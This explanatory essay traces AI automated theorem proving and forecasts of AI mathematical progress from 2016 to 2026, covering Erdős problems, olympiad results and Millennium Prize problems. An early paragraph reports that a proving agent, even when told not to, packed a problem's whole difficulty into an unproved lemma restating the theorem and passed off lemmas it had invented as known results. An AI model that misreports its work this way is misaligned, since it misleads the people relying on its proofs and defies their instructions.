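Erdős problem 125 shows how the language model and AlphaProof worked together. The problem concerns two sets, the numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and the numbers that use only those digits in base 4. The question is whether sums of one number from each set always make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to any large limit. It had been open since 1996, and the answer is no. In one run, AlphaProof proved three supporting facts but failed to prove the main one. The language model replaced the main one with three smaller claims, including that some powers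 of 3 and 4 are very close together, and AlphaProof then proved all three.

The smaller claims shortened the search as a halfway point known in advance would, but the model found them itself.

Tsoukalas and colleagues later reran the nine solved problems with a much simpler agent, in which Gemini wrote a proof, Lean reported the errors and Gemini tried again. This agent did not use AlphaProof, ranking or tree search. Surprisingly, it solved all nine, although the full agent was two to five times cheaper on two of the harder problems. Neither AlphaProof alone nor the simple agent with smaller Gemini models solved any of the nine.

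The simple agent tried only problems that the full agent had already solved, so this comparison does not show how many of the 353 the simple agent would have solved alone. The comparison still shows that a strong language model and a checker are enough to solve some open problems. Costs have also fallen quickly. *Eureka* (2026), which describes a public proof service, reports a cost of $0.17 per problem on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. The service uses an open-weight model, which anybody can download.

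When the agent failed, it often put the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, even when told not to. In other cases it relied on lemmas that it had invented but described as known results. A tired referee might have accepted some of these proofs, but Lean rejects any proof with a gap. Lean could not catch errors in the statements themselves, and for two problems the agent first proved something easier than intended because the original wording was ambiguous.

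The success rate was 2.5%. Each solved problem cost a few hundred dollars, not counting the money spent on the 344 failures. Within months, AI systems had settled some of the most famous problems in mathematics.

### Learning, computing power, libraries and human text

Between 2016 and 2026, programs learned their own heuristics, computers became much more powerful, formal libraries grew, and language models learned from most of what people had written about mathematics. All four changes probably helped programs find proofs, and some experiments separate their effects.

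Computing power mattered because researchers could use it for learning, and it would not have been enough alone. Suppose each of the 4,000 chips that trained AlphaProof had tried a billion random sequences of steps per second, far faster than Lean can check them. In 20 days they would have made about 7 × 10¹⁸ attempts, or 7% of the number needed to find a single 20-step proof with ten choices per step. The clearest evidence that learning mattered comes from the Meta group, which compared two models that made equally many attempts and found that only the one that learned kept improving.

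Polu and Sutskever measured the separate contributions to GPT-f. The percentages are the share of theorems proved in a validation set.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| About four times as many parameters | 29.0% | 31.6% |
| Training first on general web text | 31.6% | 39.6% |
| Further training on mathematics and code | 39.6% | 42.6% |
| Two rounds of learning from its own searches | 42.6% | 47.2% |
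| Eight times as many attempts per theorem | 47.3% | 56.5% |

Human-written text added 11 percentage points, more than anything else in the table, and most of that came from ordinary web pages. The contributions depend on each other, though, as the larger model gained almost twice as much from the text as the smaller one. More attempts helped a great deal, but the gain fell from 4.4 points for the first doubling to 2.5 for the last.

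Human proofs were less essential than human text. The Meta group also tested its method on identities such as cosh(3*x*) = 4cosh³(*x*) − 3cosh(*x*), with no human proofs to imitate. The model started from randomly generated theorems and then learned from its own searches. It proved 91.3% of the identities, some in more than 80 steps, while a model that did not keep learning never proved more than 36%. This is strong evidence that a program can develop a good heuristic mostly by practice, at least in a narrow area. But the group had first trained the model on mathematical papers, so the result does not show that a program could do without human text.

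Formal libraries seem to determine which areas of mathematics the methods work in, more than whether they work at all. AlphaProof needed Mathlib to state its problems and to learn Lean, but it had only 300,000 human proof steps to imitate, compared with 80 million problems to practise on. Tsoukalas and colleagues succeeded mostly in areas such as combinatorics and number theory, where Mathlib is well developed and problems often break into manageable parts.

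It is hard to tell how much of the recent progress came from training on human text and how much from model strength. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was trained on far more text than AlphaProof, solved problems that AlphaProof could not. But smaller Gemini models, presumably trained on much the same text as Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed on all nine problems, so the text alone was not enough. The larger models also had more computing power and better training in reasoning, and the comparison does not show which of these made the difference.

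Lighthill was largely right that controlling the search would take a great deal of human knowledge, but he was wrong that programs could not acquire such knowledge for themselves. They learned it from billions of words of text and from their own checked attempts at proofs, so nobody had to write rules for each branch of mathematics.

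## 2016 to 2026, forecasts about test and contest mathematics

Learned models improved at mathematics faster than almost anyone expected. Tests and contests give the clearest record of this because they have fixed questions, numerical scores and known dates. From 2016 onwards, AI researchers and professional forecasters predicted when models would succeed at them, and most of the predicted dates were too late.

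### Three surveys of AI researchers

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. They ran the survey in May and June 2016, and 352 people replied, about a fifth of those contacted.

Two of the 32 milestones were mathematical. One was to do as well as the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for North American undergraduates. The other was to "routinely and autonomously" come up with and prove theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal. Respondents expected these two to come later than any of the others, including writing a best-selling novel.

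Grace's group, AI Impacts, repeated the survey twice with nearly the same questions. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) drew 738 replies. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) drew 2,778, because its survey went to authors from six conferences and journals instead of two. The table shows when respondents thought AI would have an even chance of reaching each milestone.

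| Survey | Putnam | Publishable theorems |
|---|---|---|
| May to June 2016 | About 2050 | About 2060 |
| June to August 2022 | 2027 | 2037 |
| October 2023 | 2033 or earlier | About 2045 |

The rows are not strictly comparable because they use different methods. For 2022, the essayist Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, took the median of the individual answers. The same method would give 2051 and 2066 for 2016. The other two rows come from averaging every respondent's probability curve. GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but when Grace and colleagues compared the two on the same basis, the theorem forecast had moved by about a month. It appears to slip by eight years in the table because the method changes between those rows.

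AI reached the Putnam milestone in 2025. That November, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student scored 90. The 2016 forecast put the milestone about 25 years too late, and the 2022 forecast about two years too late.

The theorem milestone is harder to judge. By late 2026 AI systems could prove publishable theorems, but it is less clear how often they also thought of theorems worth publishing. In 2023 Grace and colleagues added a question about solving a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, without further human input, and the combined forecast was 27 years. OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem less than three years later, although with human help on strategy.

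The individual forecasts behind these dates varied widely. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) lists the answers of 18 people who estimated in 2016 how many years it would take for the Putnam milestone to have a 50% chance of being reached. Their answers ranged from 5 to 1,000 years, with a median of 35. The milestone was reached after about nine and a half years, and more than three-quarters of the 18 had given a longer estimate.

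Many respondents probably had no worked-out view. Alexander suspects that they chose a number of years that sounded right for an easy, medium or hard problem, and would have chosen much the same number in any year. The survey results are good evidence for this. The 2022 survey included a few milestones that AI had already reached, such as playing poker well enough to win the World Series, which the median respondent expected in 2027. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later.

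Mathematics was the exception. Over the same six years, the Putnam forecast moved 24 years earlier and the theorem forecast 29 years earlier, by far the largest changes on the list. AI researchers had therefore noticed progress in mathematics, and their revised Putnam forecast was close to the right date.

### The MATH forecasts of 2021

In early 2021 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school mathematics contests. The best model solved about 7% of them, while computer science students scored between 40% and 90%. The researchers thought substantial progress would need better algorithms, because accuracy was "increasing very slowly with model size" (quoted in the blog Planned Obsolescence). In issue 240 of *Import AI*, a newsletter on AI research, Clark (2021) introduced MATH as "one area where just scaling things up doesn't help".

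Jacob Steinhardt, whose group had made the dataset, then paid for forecasts through Hypermind, a platform where people earn money for accurate predictions. In August and September 2021, between 60 and 70 people forecast the best score any model would reach on four tests by the end of June in each of the next four years. The prize pool was $5,000 per test. The table shows the forecasts for June 2022.

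| Test | Best score forecast | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

On MATH and MMLU, the results fell outside forecasters' 90% confidence ranges. The forecasters had expected MATH scores to pass 50% only in 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that surprisingly bold. In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, Steinhardt (2022) concluded that progress had been "much faster than predicted". Models fell short of the forecast only on a test of robustness to altered images. Steinhardt found it somewhat worrying that robustness had lagged behind ability, though a single test is weak evidence of a general pattern.

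The size of the miss was partly luck. Google announced the 50.3% result, from its Minerva model, on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted. If the company had waited a day, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. They would still have been badly wrong about the following year, for which they had forecast 21%.

Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, so some might otherwise have given wider ranges. The limit does not explain the miss on MATH. Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit, and Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best MATH score in 2026 would be above 50.3%.

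Steinhardt had written that he expected less progress than the Hypermind forecasters did, and he believed that most of his colleagues expected even less. In July 2022 he published his own forecasts for the following June, after an hour's discussion with his research group. This time they listed possible sources of improvement, such as larger models and more mathematical training text, and estimated how much each would add. The best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast, and the best MMLU score was slightly above his median for that test. The Metaculus forecast was about as accurate. One large surprise and an hour spent on the causes of progress had apparently removed most of the bias.

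### Olympiad gold

The International Mathematical Olympiad has six problems worth seven points each, set over two days with four and a half hours each day. AI systems went from just below a gold-medal score to full marks in two years.

| Olympiad | AI systems | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, from Google DeepMind | 28 of 42 points, one short of gold |
| July 2025 | An experimental OpenAI model, and Google's Gemini Deep Think | 35 points each, enough for gold |
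| July 2026 | Systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu | Full marks |

In 2024, people translated the problems into Lean for the systems, which took up to three days on some of them. The 2025 systems read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contest's time limit. AFP reported the systems' perfect scores in 2026, when seven of the 666 human contestants also scored full marks.

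The largest set of forecasts about olympiad gold comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and subject experts make forecasts, debate them and then revise them. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of each of the four questions about AI tests.

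| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The Brier scores for the olympiad question are:

superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95

experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84

Both scores are close to 1, the worst possible. The experts had thought gold almost four times as likely as the other group did, but the scores barely reflect this because the Brier score differs little between small probabilities. If no system had won gold, the two groups would have scored 0.0005 and 0.007, both nearly perfect.

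The superforecasters do not seem to have been following the field closely. In the first round they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, though Minerva reached 50.3% the same summer they made that forecast. Some had run out of time to look for recent results, and they raised their forecasts in later rounds.

### The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who study the risks of advanced AI, had already disagreed about the same event. In an exchange in November 2021, Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win olympiad gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano turned the disagreement into a public bet in February 2022, for credit as forecasters, not money.

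Their larger disagreement was about how AI advances. Christiano expects mostly gradual progress, visible beforehand in weaker systems, and in 2021 systems were far from olympiad standard. He had also revised his estimate after looking up past problems and the scores needed for medals. Yudkowsky thinks abilities can arrive abruptly and that trends give little warning of when, so he was less willing to rule out a particular achievement within four years.

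Yudkowsky won. If we take their limits as their forecasts, his Brier score is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85. Neither is good, and Yudkowsky had also thought that gold was more likely not to happen. Christiano had said beforehand that a win would earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1

If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned log₂(0.92 / 0.84), about 0.13 bits. One bit turns even odds between two views into odds of two to one. That shift is a reason to take Yudkowsky's picture of AI progress more seriously, but settling the argument would take many such bets.

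Christiano's second forecast was more accurate. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any olympiad from 2022 to 2025 under contest conditions. In 2025 neither gold-winning system solved problem 6, the hardest that year. AlphaProof had solved problem 6 in 2024, which only five students managed, but this didn't count because it took too long and because Christiano's rule for identifying the hardest problem picked problem 3 that year. The rule chose problem 3 because it was about combinatorics, while problem 6 was about algebra. The perfect scores came one year after his deadline.

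He had also said that if he lost, and AI won Olympiad gold by 2025, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from about 25% to about 40%. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Few forecasters state in advance how a result in mathematics should change their view of AI in general. By his figures, a gold would be substantial evidence about transformative AI but would not settle whether it arrives by 2040.

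### Szegedy's early dates

Christian Szegedy, a computer scientist at Google who had helped build DeepMath, was much more optimistic. According to a 2023 *New York Times* report, he predicted in 2019 that within a decade a computer system would match or exceed the best human mathematicians at solving problems. In 2022 he brought the date forward to 2026.

He explained his reasoning in a 2020 essay. Formal libraries were too small to train a strong prover, but people had written an enormous amount of mathematics in ordinary language. If a model learned to translate that mathematics into a formal language, a prover could practise on the translations, and a proof checker would confirm its successes. The stronger prover would then help improve the translator. In 2022 he and his colleagues found that a general language model, with no special training for the task, could perfectly translate about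 a quarter of a set of contest problems.

Szegedy gave no resolution criteria, so nobody can score his prediction exactly. But in 2026 AI systems settled problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, and his revised date came closest of the forecasts in this section. His reasons were about half right. AlphaProof learned from millions of translated problems, much as he had proposed, but the systems that won gold in 2025 worked in ordinary language without translating anything.

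Simon had also extrapolated from an early system he built, and his prediction was decades too early, so a builder's confidence is a poor guide by itself. Szegedy had a better argument because he identified a specific obstacle, the shortage of formal training data, and a way around it that researchers could test within a year or two.

### Why most of the forecasts were too late

Scores on MATH were improving slowly in 2021, and "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" reasonably warned that larger models alone would not be enough. But low scores on problems with many steps reveal little about how close a model is to solving them, because a model that gets nine steps right on a ten-step problem can still fail it.

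| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of solving the problem |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 76.5% | 7% |
| 93.4% | 50% |
| 99% | 90% |

Raising accuracy on each step from 70% to 76.5% adds only four percentage points to the test score, while raising it from there to 93.4% adds 43. This is a rough picture, since real problems vary in length and models can correct their mistakes, but it shows how test scores can stay nearly flat and then rise suddenly even when the underlying improvement is steady.

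Forecasters also had few data points from which to draw a trend. When they made the Hypermind forecasts, the published MATH results came from little more than two models, GPT-2 and GPT-3. Results on other tests had already shown that a low first score could rise quickly. On LAMBADA, in which a model must supply the last word of a passage, the best result went from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's release. Forecasters who looked at that history should have given wider ranges for MATH, even if their medians stayed the same.

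The survey respondents seem to have ranked tasks by how hard they are for people. In 2016 they expected AI to need about three years to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds and about six to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant. Alexander found in 2023 that neither had happened. People find the Putnam much harder than folding a shirt, but a language model can train on millions of pages of mathematics and has no comparable record of how hands move cloth. Planned Obsolescence notes the same pattern across the 2016 milestones, with language and programming arriving sooner than expected and games and robotics later.

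Forecasters also did not foresee how much companies would spend. In the 2022 tournament, both groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost about $100 million to $180 million. The following spring, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Someone who relied on the tournament's cost forecasts would have predicted olympiad gold too late, even if they had correctly judged what a given amount of computing power could achieve.

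### Evidence against a general rule

Forecasters do not always underestimate technology, so it does not follow that everyone should simply bring their dates forward. In the 2022 tournament, they were much too optimistic about green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

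Earlier forecasts about AI were not consistently too late either. By Alexander's count, respondents to the 2016 survey predicted six milestones too early and six too late. Rethink Priorities gives them a Brier score of 0.21 on the milestones that had come due, slightly better than answering 50% every time. Open Philanthropy cites a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast for 2025 was about right on AI tests but too low on AI companies' revenue. The large underestimates were mainly in forecasts made in 2021 and 2022, when language models were improving unusually quickly, and in long-range forecasts made before then.

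The tournament also gives reason to be wary of trusting judgement over simple rules. Across the 38 questions, individual superforecasters and experts did no better than rules that predicted no change or a continuation of the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. Extending the trend is therefore a sensible starting point where there is a long record, but MATH had almost no record in 2021.

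Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, although the experts were clearly more accurate on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute then checked whether participants' accuracy was correlated with their views on the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100, and found that every correlation was close to zero. AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* likewise found no clear sign that people who did well on near-term milestones would do well on distant ones. The experts' better record on olympiad gold is a reason to prefer their forecasts of next year's test scores, but it is weak evidence about whose view of the long-run risks is right.

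## 2020 to 2026, forecasts about famous open problems

Many people who accepted that AI could win olympiad gold still expected famous open problems to take much longer, because specialists had failed to solve them for decades. Contest problems, by comparison, have known solutions that a talented student can find in a few hours. In 2026 AI systems settled several of the famous open problems, including two Millennium Prize Problems, earlier than almost every recorded forecast.

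### What the LEAP panel expected

The fullest record comes from LEAP, which surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public in August and September 2025. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

A yearly chance is easier to compare with events. If the chance *h* is the same every year, the probability of no solution after *t* years is (1 − *h*)ᵗ. The end of 2030 was about 5.3 years away, so

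(1 − *h*)⁵·³ = 0.8, which gives *h* ≈ 0.04.

The median expert therefore gave AI about a 4% chance per year, rising to about 7% in the 2030s. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof 51 weeks after the survey closed.

The better estimate of what the experts thought is 4% a year, because most of them were probably forecasting when the problem would be solved and ignoring the Clay Institute's two-year wait after publication. Under that rule, a solution counts by the end of 2030 only if it is published by the end of 2028, which would raise the implied chance to between 6% and 7% a year. But the 10% forecast for 2027 would then mean a 10% chance of a published solution in the last few months of 2025, and hardly anyone can have believed that.

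A quarter of the experts gave a probability of at least 50% for 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Those with high forecasts thought ordinary improvements to language models would be enough, especially with tools such as Lean and human collaborators, which is close to what happened. Those with low forecasts often argued that the problems required deep new concepts, which AI would need an entirely new architecture to produce. One specialist wrote that current AI did not seem able to do "this sort of creative mathematical work at all". Another respondent cited the Clay Institute's president, who thought in June 2025 that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the prize problems.

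The panel also forecast scores on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert expected a best score of 75% by 2030, and that 23% of the experts expected at least 90% on the easiest three of FrontierMath's four tiers.

Elsewhere, the same report at first stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, when the survey had asked what share of the panel would choose that description in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording after readers objected. The correction did not affect the mathematics forecasts, which turned out far too low. At the time of the survey, the best systems solved less than 10% of FrontierMath's hardest tier. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version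 of that tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

### How Dan Mayland reached 40%

Mayland, the superforecaster who had almost ruled out 2027 because of the prize rules, gave a probability of 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. In an interview with the Forecasting Research Institute, he explained step by step how he approached the question, and such accounts are rare.

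Mayland first considered the wording of the question. The Clay Institute had accepted only one solution so far, to the Poincaré conjecture, and had taken seven years to do so. Five specialists would also have to agree that the AI's contribution was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". Mayland thought some people might read this requirement more generously, so he allowed for extra uncertainty.

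Mayland then looked for a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. One solution in the 25 years since the Institute announced the prizes is a rate of 4% a year. The median expert's forecast implied the same yearly chance for AI, as if AI would solve these problems as fast as people had. Mayland thought even this rate was too high, because the problems had been open for roughly 100 years on average. Seven problems open for a century each make 700 problem-years with one solution, which gives a chance of less than 1% a year that any of the remaining six will be solved.

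Benchmarks didn't help him much because he could not tell whether success on FrontierMath or at the olympiad predicted success on problems that take years of thought. He also kept in mind Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse, and tried not to give too much weight to how extremely difficult the problems looked to him.

A statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, influenced Mayland's forecast the most. In January 2025, Hassabis had said that his company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" a prize problem, perhaps within a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. Mayland wondered whether Hassabis was exaggerating, but decided to take him fairly seriously and was surprised that the rest of the panel had not given the statement more weight.

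Hassabis's year and a half ended in July 2026, and a different company produced the proof about two months later. His forecast was wrong about DeepMind, but it was excellent evidence that this problem was within reach. Mathematicians had been closing in on it for years. Diego Córdoba told Quanta Magazine that ten years ago "nobody believed there was a singularity for Navier-Stokes", meaning a point where the fluid's speed becomes infinite. A computer-assisted result in 2013 began to change minds. By 2023, Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had produced singularities in the simpler Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, by applying a force that was not smooth enough to meet the prize conditions. A base rate averaged over seven problems leaves out this evidence about Navier-Stokes.

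Since Mayland did account for the two-year wait, his 40% implies about a 14% chance each year that somebody would publish a solution. That was still low, but more than three times the median expert's figure.

### Forecasts that were too early, and others that were too late

Some forecasts were too optimistic. In 2024, Aidan McLau thought it 60% likely that one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. None did, which gives him a Brier score of 0.36. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection that checks old forecasts, also lists a programmer who offered to bet up to $100,000 that by the end of 2025 an AI would prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could. No AI did so by then. Most of the collected forecasts about 2025 overestimated AI, although people who make bold short-term forecasts are not a representative sample.

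McLau missed by less than nine months, while the forecasters who looked cautious at the time missed by much more. In November 2025, 230 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) put the probability at 38%. Another Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), had a median forecast of June 2035 in November 2025 and December 2035 in June 2026. The prediction market *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* stood at 31% in July 2025.

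Even the companies building the systems could be too cautious. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. AI models' forecasts were no better. In May 2026, six models answered Opper's question *Will an LLM solve any Millennium Math problem before 2035?*, all with a no. One answer cited "historical stagnation", the same reasoning that had led many people to low forecasts.

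### May to September 2026

The first result to settle a fairly well-known problem came in May. In 1946, Paul Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among *n* points in the plane grows only slightly faster than *n*, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, it stays below *n*¹⁺ᵋ once *n* is large enough. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements with too many such pairs, and Will Sawin then showed that the number can exceed *n*¹·⁰¹⁴.

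Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). Timothy Gowers said in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the model had used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but that no human deserved credit for the solution itself. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) that AI has an advantage with complicated constructions, because so many parts have to fit together at once. A sceptic could therefore still argue that the problem was unusually well suited to machines.

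In August, Anthropic published an advance on the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Over several decades, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these zeros lie there. An unreleased version of Claude raised this bound to 67.2%.

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how this happened. Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. Two of these developed the main ideas, 13 contributed to them, 30 tried and failed to develop new ideas, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the paper. Sumner's later contributions were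 mostly messages such as "keep going". The whole effort used 31 million output tokens.

Humans contributed more than that suggests, because Claude had combined two existing lines of research, one of them very recent. Two mathematicians at Anthropic studied the proof, two outside experts examined it, and Claude helped a colleague of theirs translate it into Lean.

Raising the percentage further would not necessarily have led to a proof of the full hypothesis, because even at 100% there could be exceptions too rare to affect the proportion. Anthropic did not expect Claude's techniques to prove the hypothesis, and Howlett made the same distinction for the public in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*. Both were right about the result, but a reader who concluded that a proof of the hypothesis was still far off would have been wrong within fifteen weeks.

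The Navier–Stokes proof followed on 8 September. It shows that a fluid starting at rest, pushed by a smooth force, can reach infinite speed in a finite time while its total energy stays finite. The equations can then no longer describe the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the work in unusual detail.

On 1 September, OpenAI heard a rumour that somebody had solved two prize problems. It launched groups of agents on all the open ones, some trying to prove a statement and others trying to disprove it. About 100 agents settled a related question about the Euler equations in some 50 hours. Staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target and moved agents to it from the other problems. They also had another AI system collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the rest. The successful group of about 10,000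 agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, some 4,200 times as many as Claude's August result had taken. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

People therefore chose the target, redirected the effort and supplied the strategy the proof built on, but they did not write the proof. How much else they supplied is disputed. The rumour came from the work of Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who had solved a version of the Euler problem, not a prize problem. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that Bubeck denied the company had used their prompts or proofs. OpenAI could not entirely rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve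 its models.

Whether or not that is true, the result surprised even Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, who had done the groundwork for it. Córdoba said they were "a little bit in shock".

### October to December 2026

On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of results. Häggström's *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026) reports 722 manuscripts, Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports 706 significant results, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) gives a count of 377. Quanta may have counted several papers on one question as a single result, which would help explain its lower figure.

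The most important result was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis that allows zeros off the critical line, but only up to a fixed distance from it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives this distance as 3/8 in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The positions of the zeros limit how far the number of primes can be from the standard estimate. For the primes up to 10²⁴, ignoring smaller factors, the new result limits the error to about 10²¹, while the full hypothesis would limit it to about 10¹². Maksym Radziwiłł, whose techniques the proof partly used, told Quanta Magazine that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one.

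Forecasts for the full hypothesis moved, but far too little. The table combines two Metaculus questions with a guess by the mathematician Terence Tao. Häggström and Williams both report Tao's guess, and *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the Metaculus forecast for July.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Expected date of a proof |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Metaculus, 21 forecasters | December 2059 |
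| July 2026 | Metaculus | The 2040s |
| October 2026 | Tao | About 2050, with AI assistance |
| Mid-November 2026 | Metaculus | 2035 |

Alpöge announced a proof on 20 November. Mowshowitz points out that many Metaculus users rarely update their forecasts, so the true expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though still much later than 2026. Tao mentioned his date in conversation and gave no probability, so nobody can score it properly.

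A few people were less surprised. At dinner the night before the announcement, someone asked Aaronson whether a proof was still several years away, and he answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more. A commenter on his blog had bet a penny that somebody would resolve the hypothesis by the end of 2027.

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge released a four-page note and the Lean code but no paper. By Alpöge's account, the work began with an idea in OpenAI's October release and ended less than six weeks later, on 16 November. He thought of combining two techniques that worked in a simplified setting, and he found the corresponding setting for the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Quanta Magazine judges that this proof, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed its human guide's expertise.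 In August, a non-mathematician's encouragement had produced an advance but no proof, which supports this judgment.

The code is 17.4 million lines long, which Williams thinks is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rebuilt and rechecked it, and put the chance of anything suspicious at "approximately zero" (Faisal, 2026, *Independent Mathematicians Say Claude's Riemann Proof Is 'Almost Certainly True'*).

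A human proof may also exist. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a draft of more than 900 pages without AI and had shown it to other mathematicians months earlier. He says it is far from ready and has problems. If it holds up, the forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis were too late even for a proof by humans.

Three days after the Riemann announcement, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question. The proofs show that additions and multiplications alone give no way to calculate the permanent of a large square table of numbers comparably fast to the known ways of calculating its determinant. The determinant is a sum of products, some with plus signs and some with minus signs, while the permanent has only plus signs. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Both proofs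 come with Lean versions, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called the theorem "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

On 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Six papers construct spaces that can be stretched and bent into an ordinary four-dimensional sphere, but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean has checked the main result. The Poincaré conjecture on the Clay Institute's list, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002 and 2003, is a separate problem.

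### The problems that remain, and the forecasts about them

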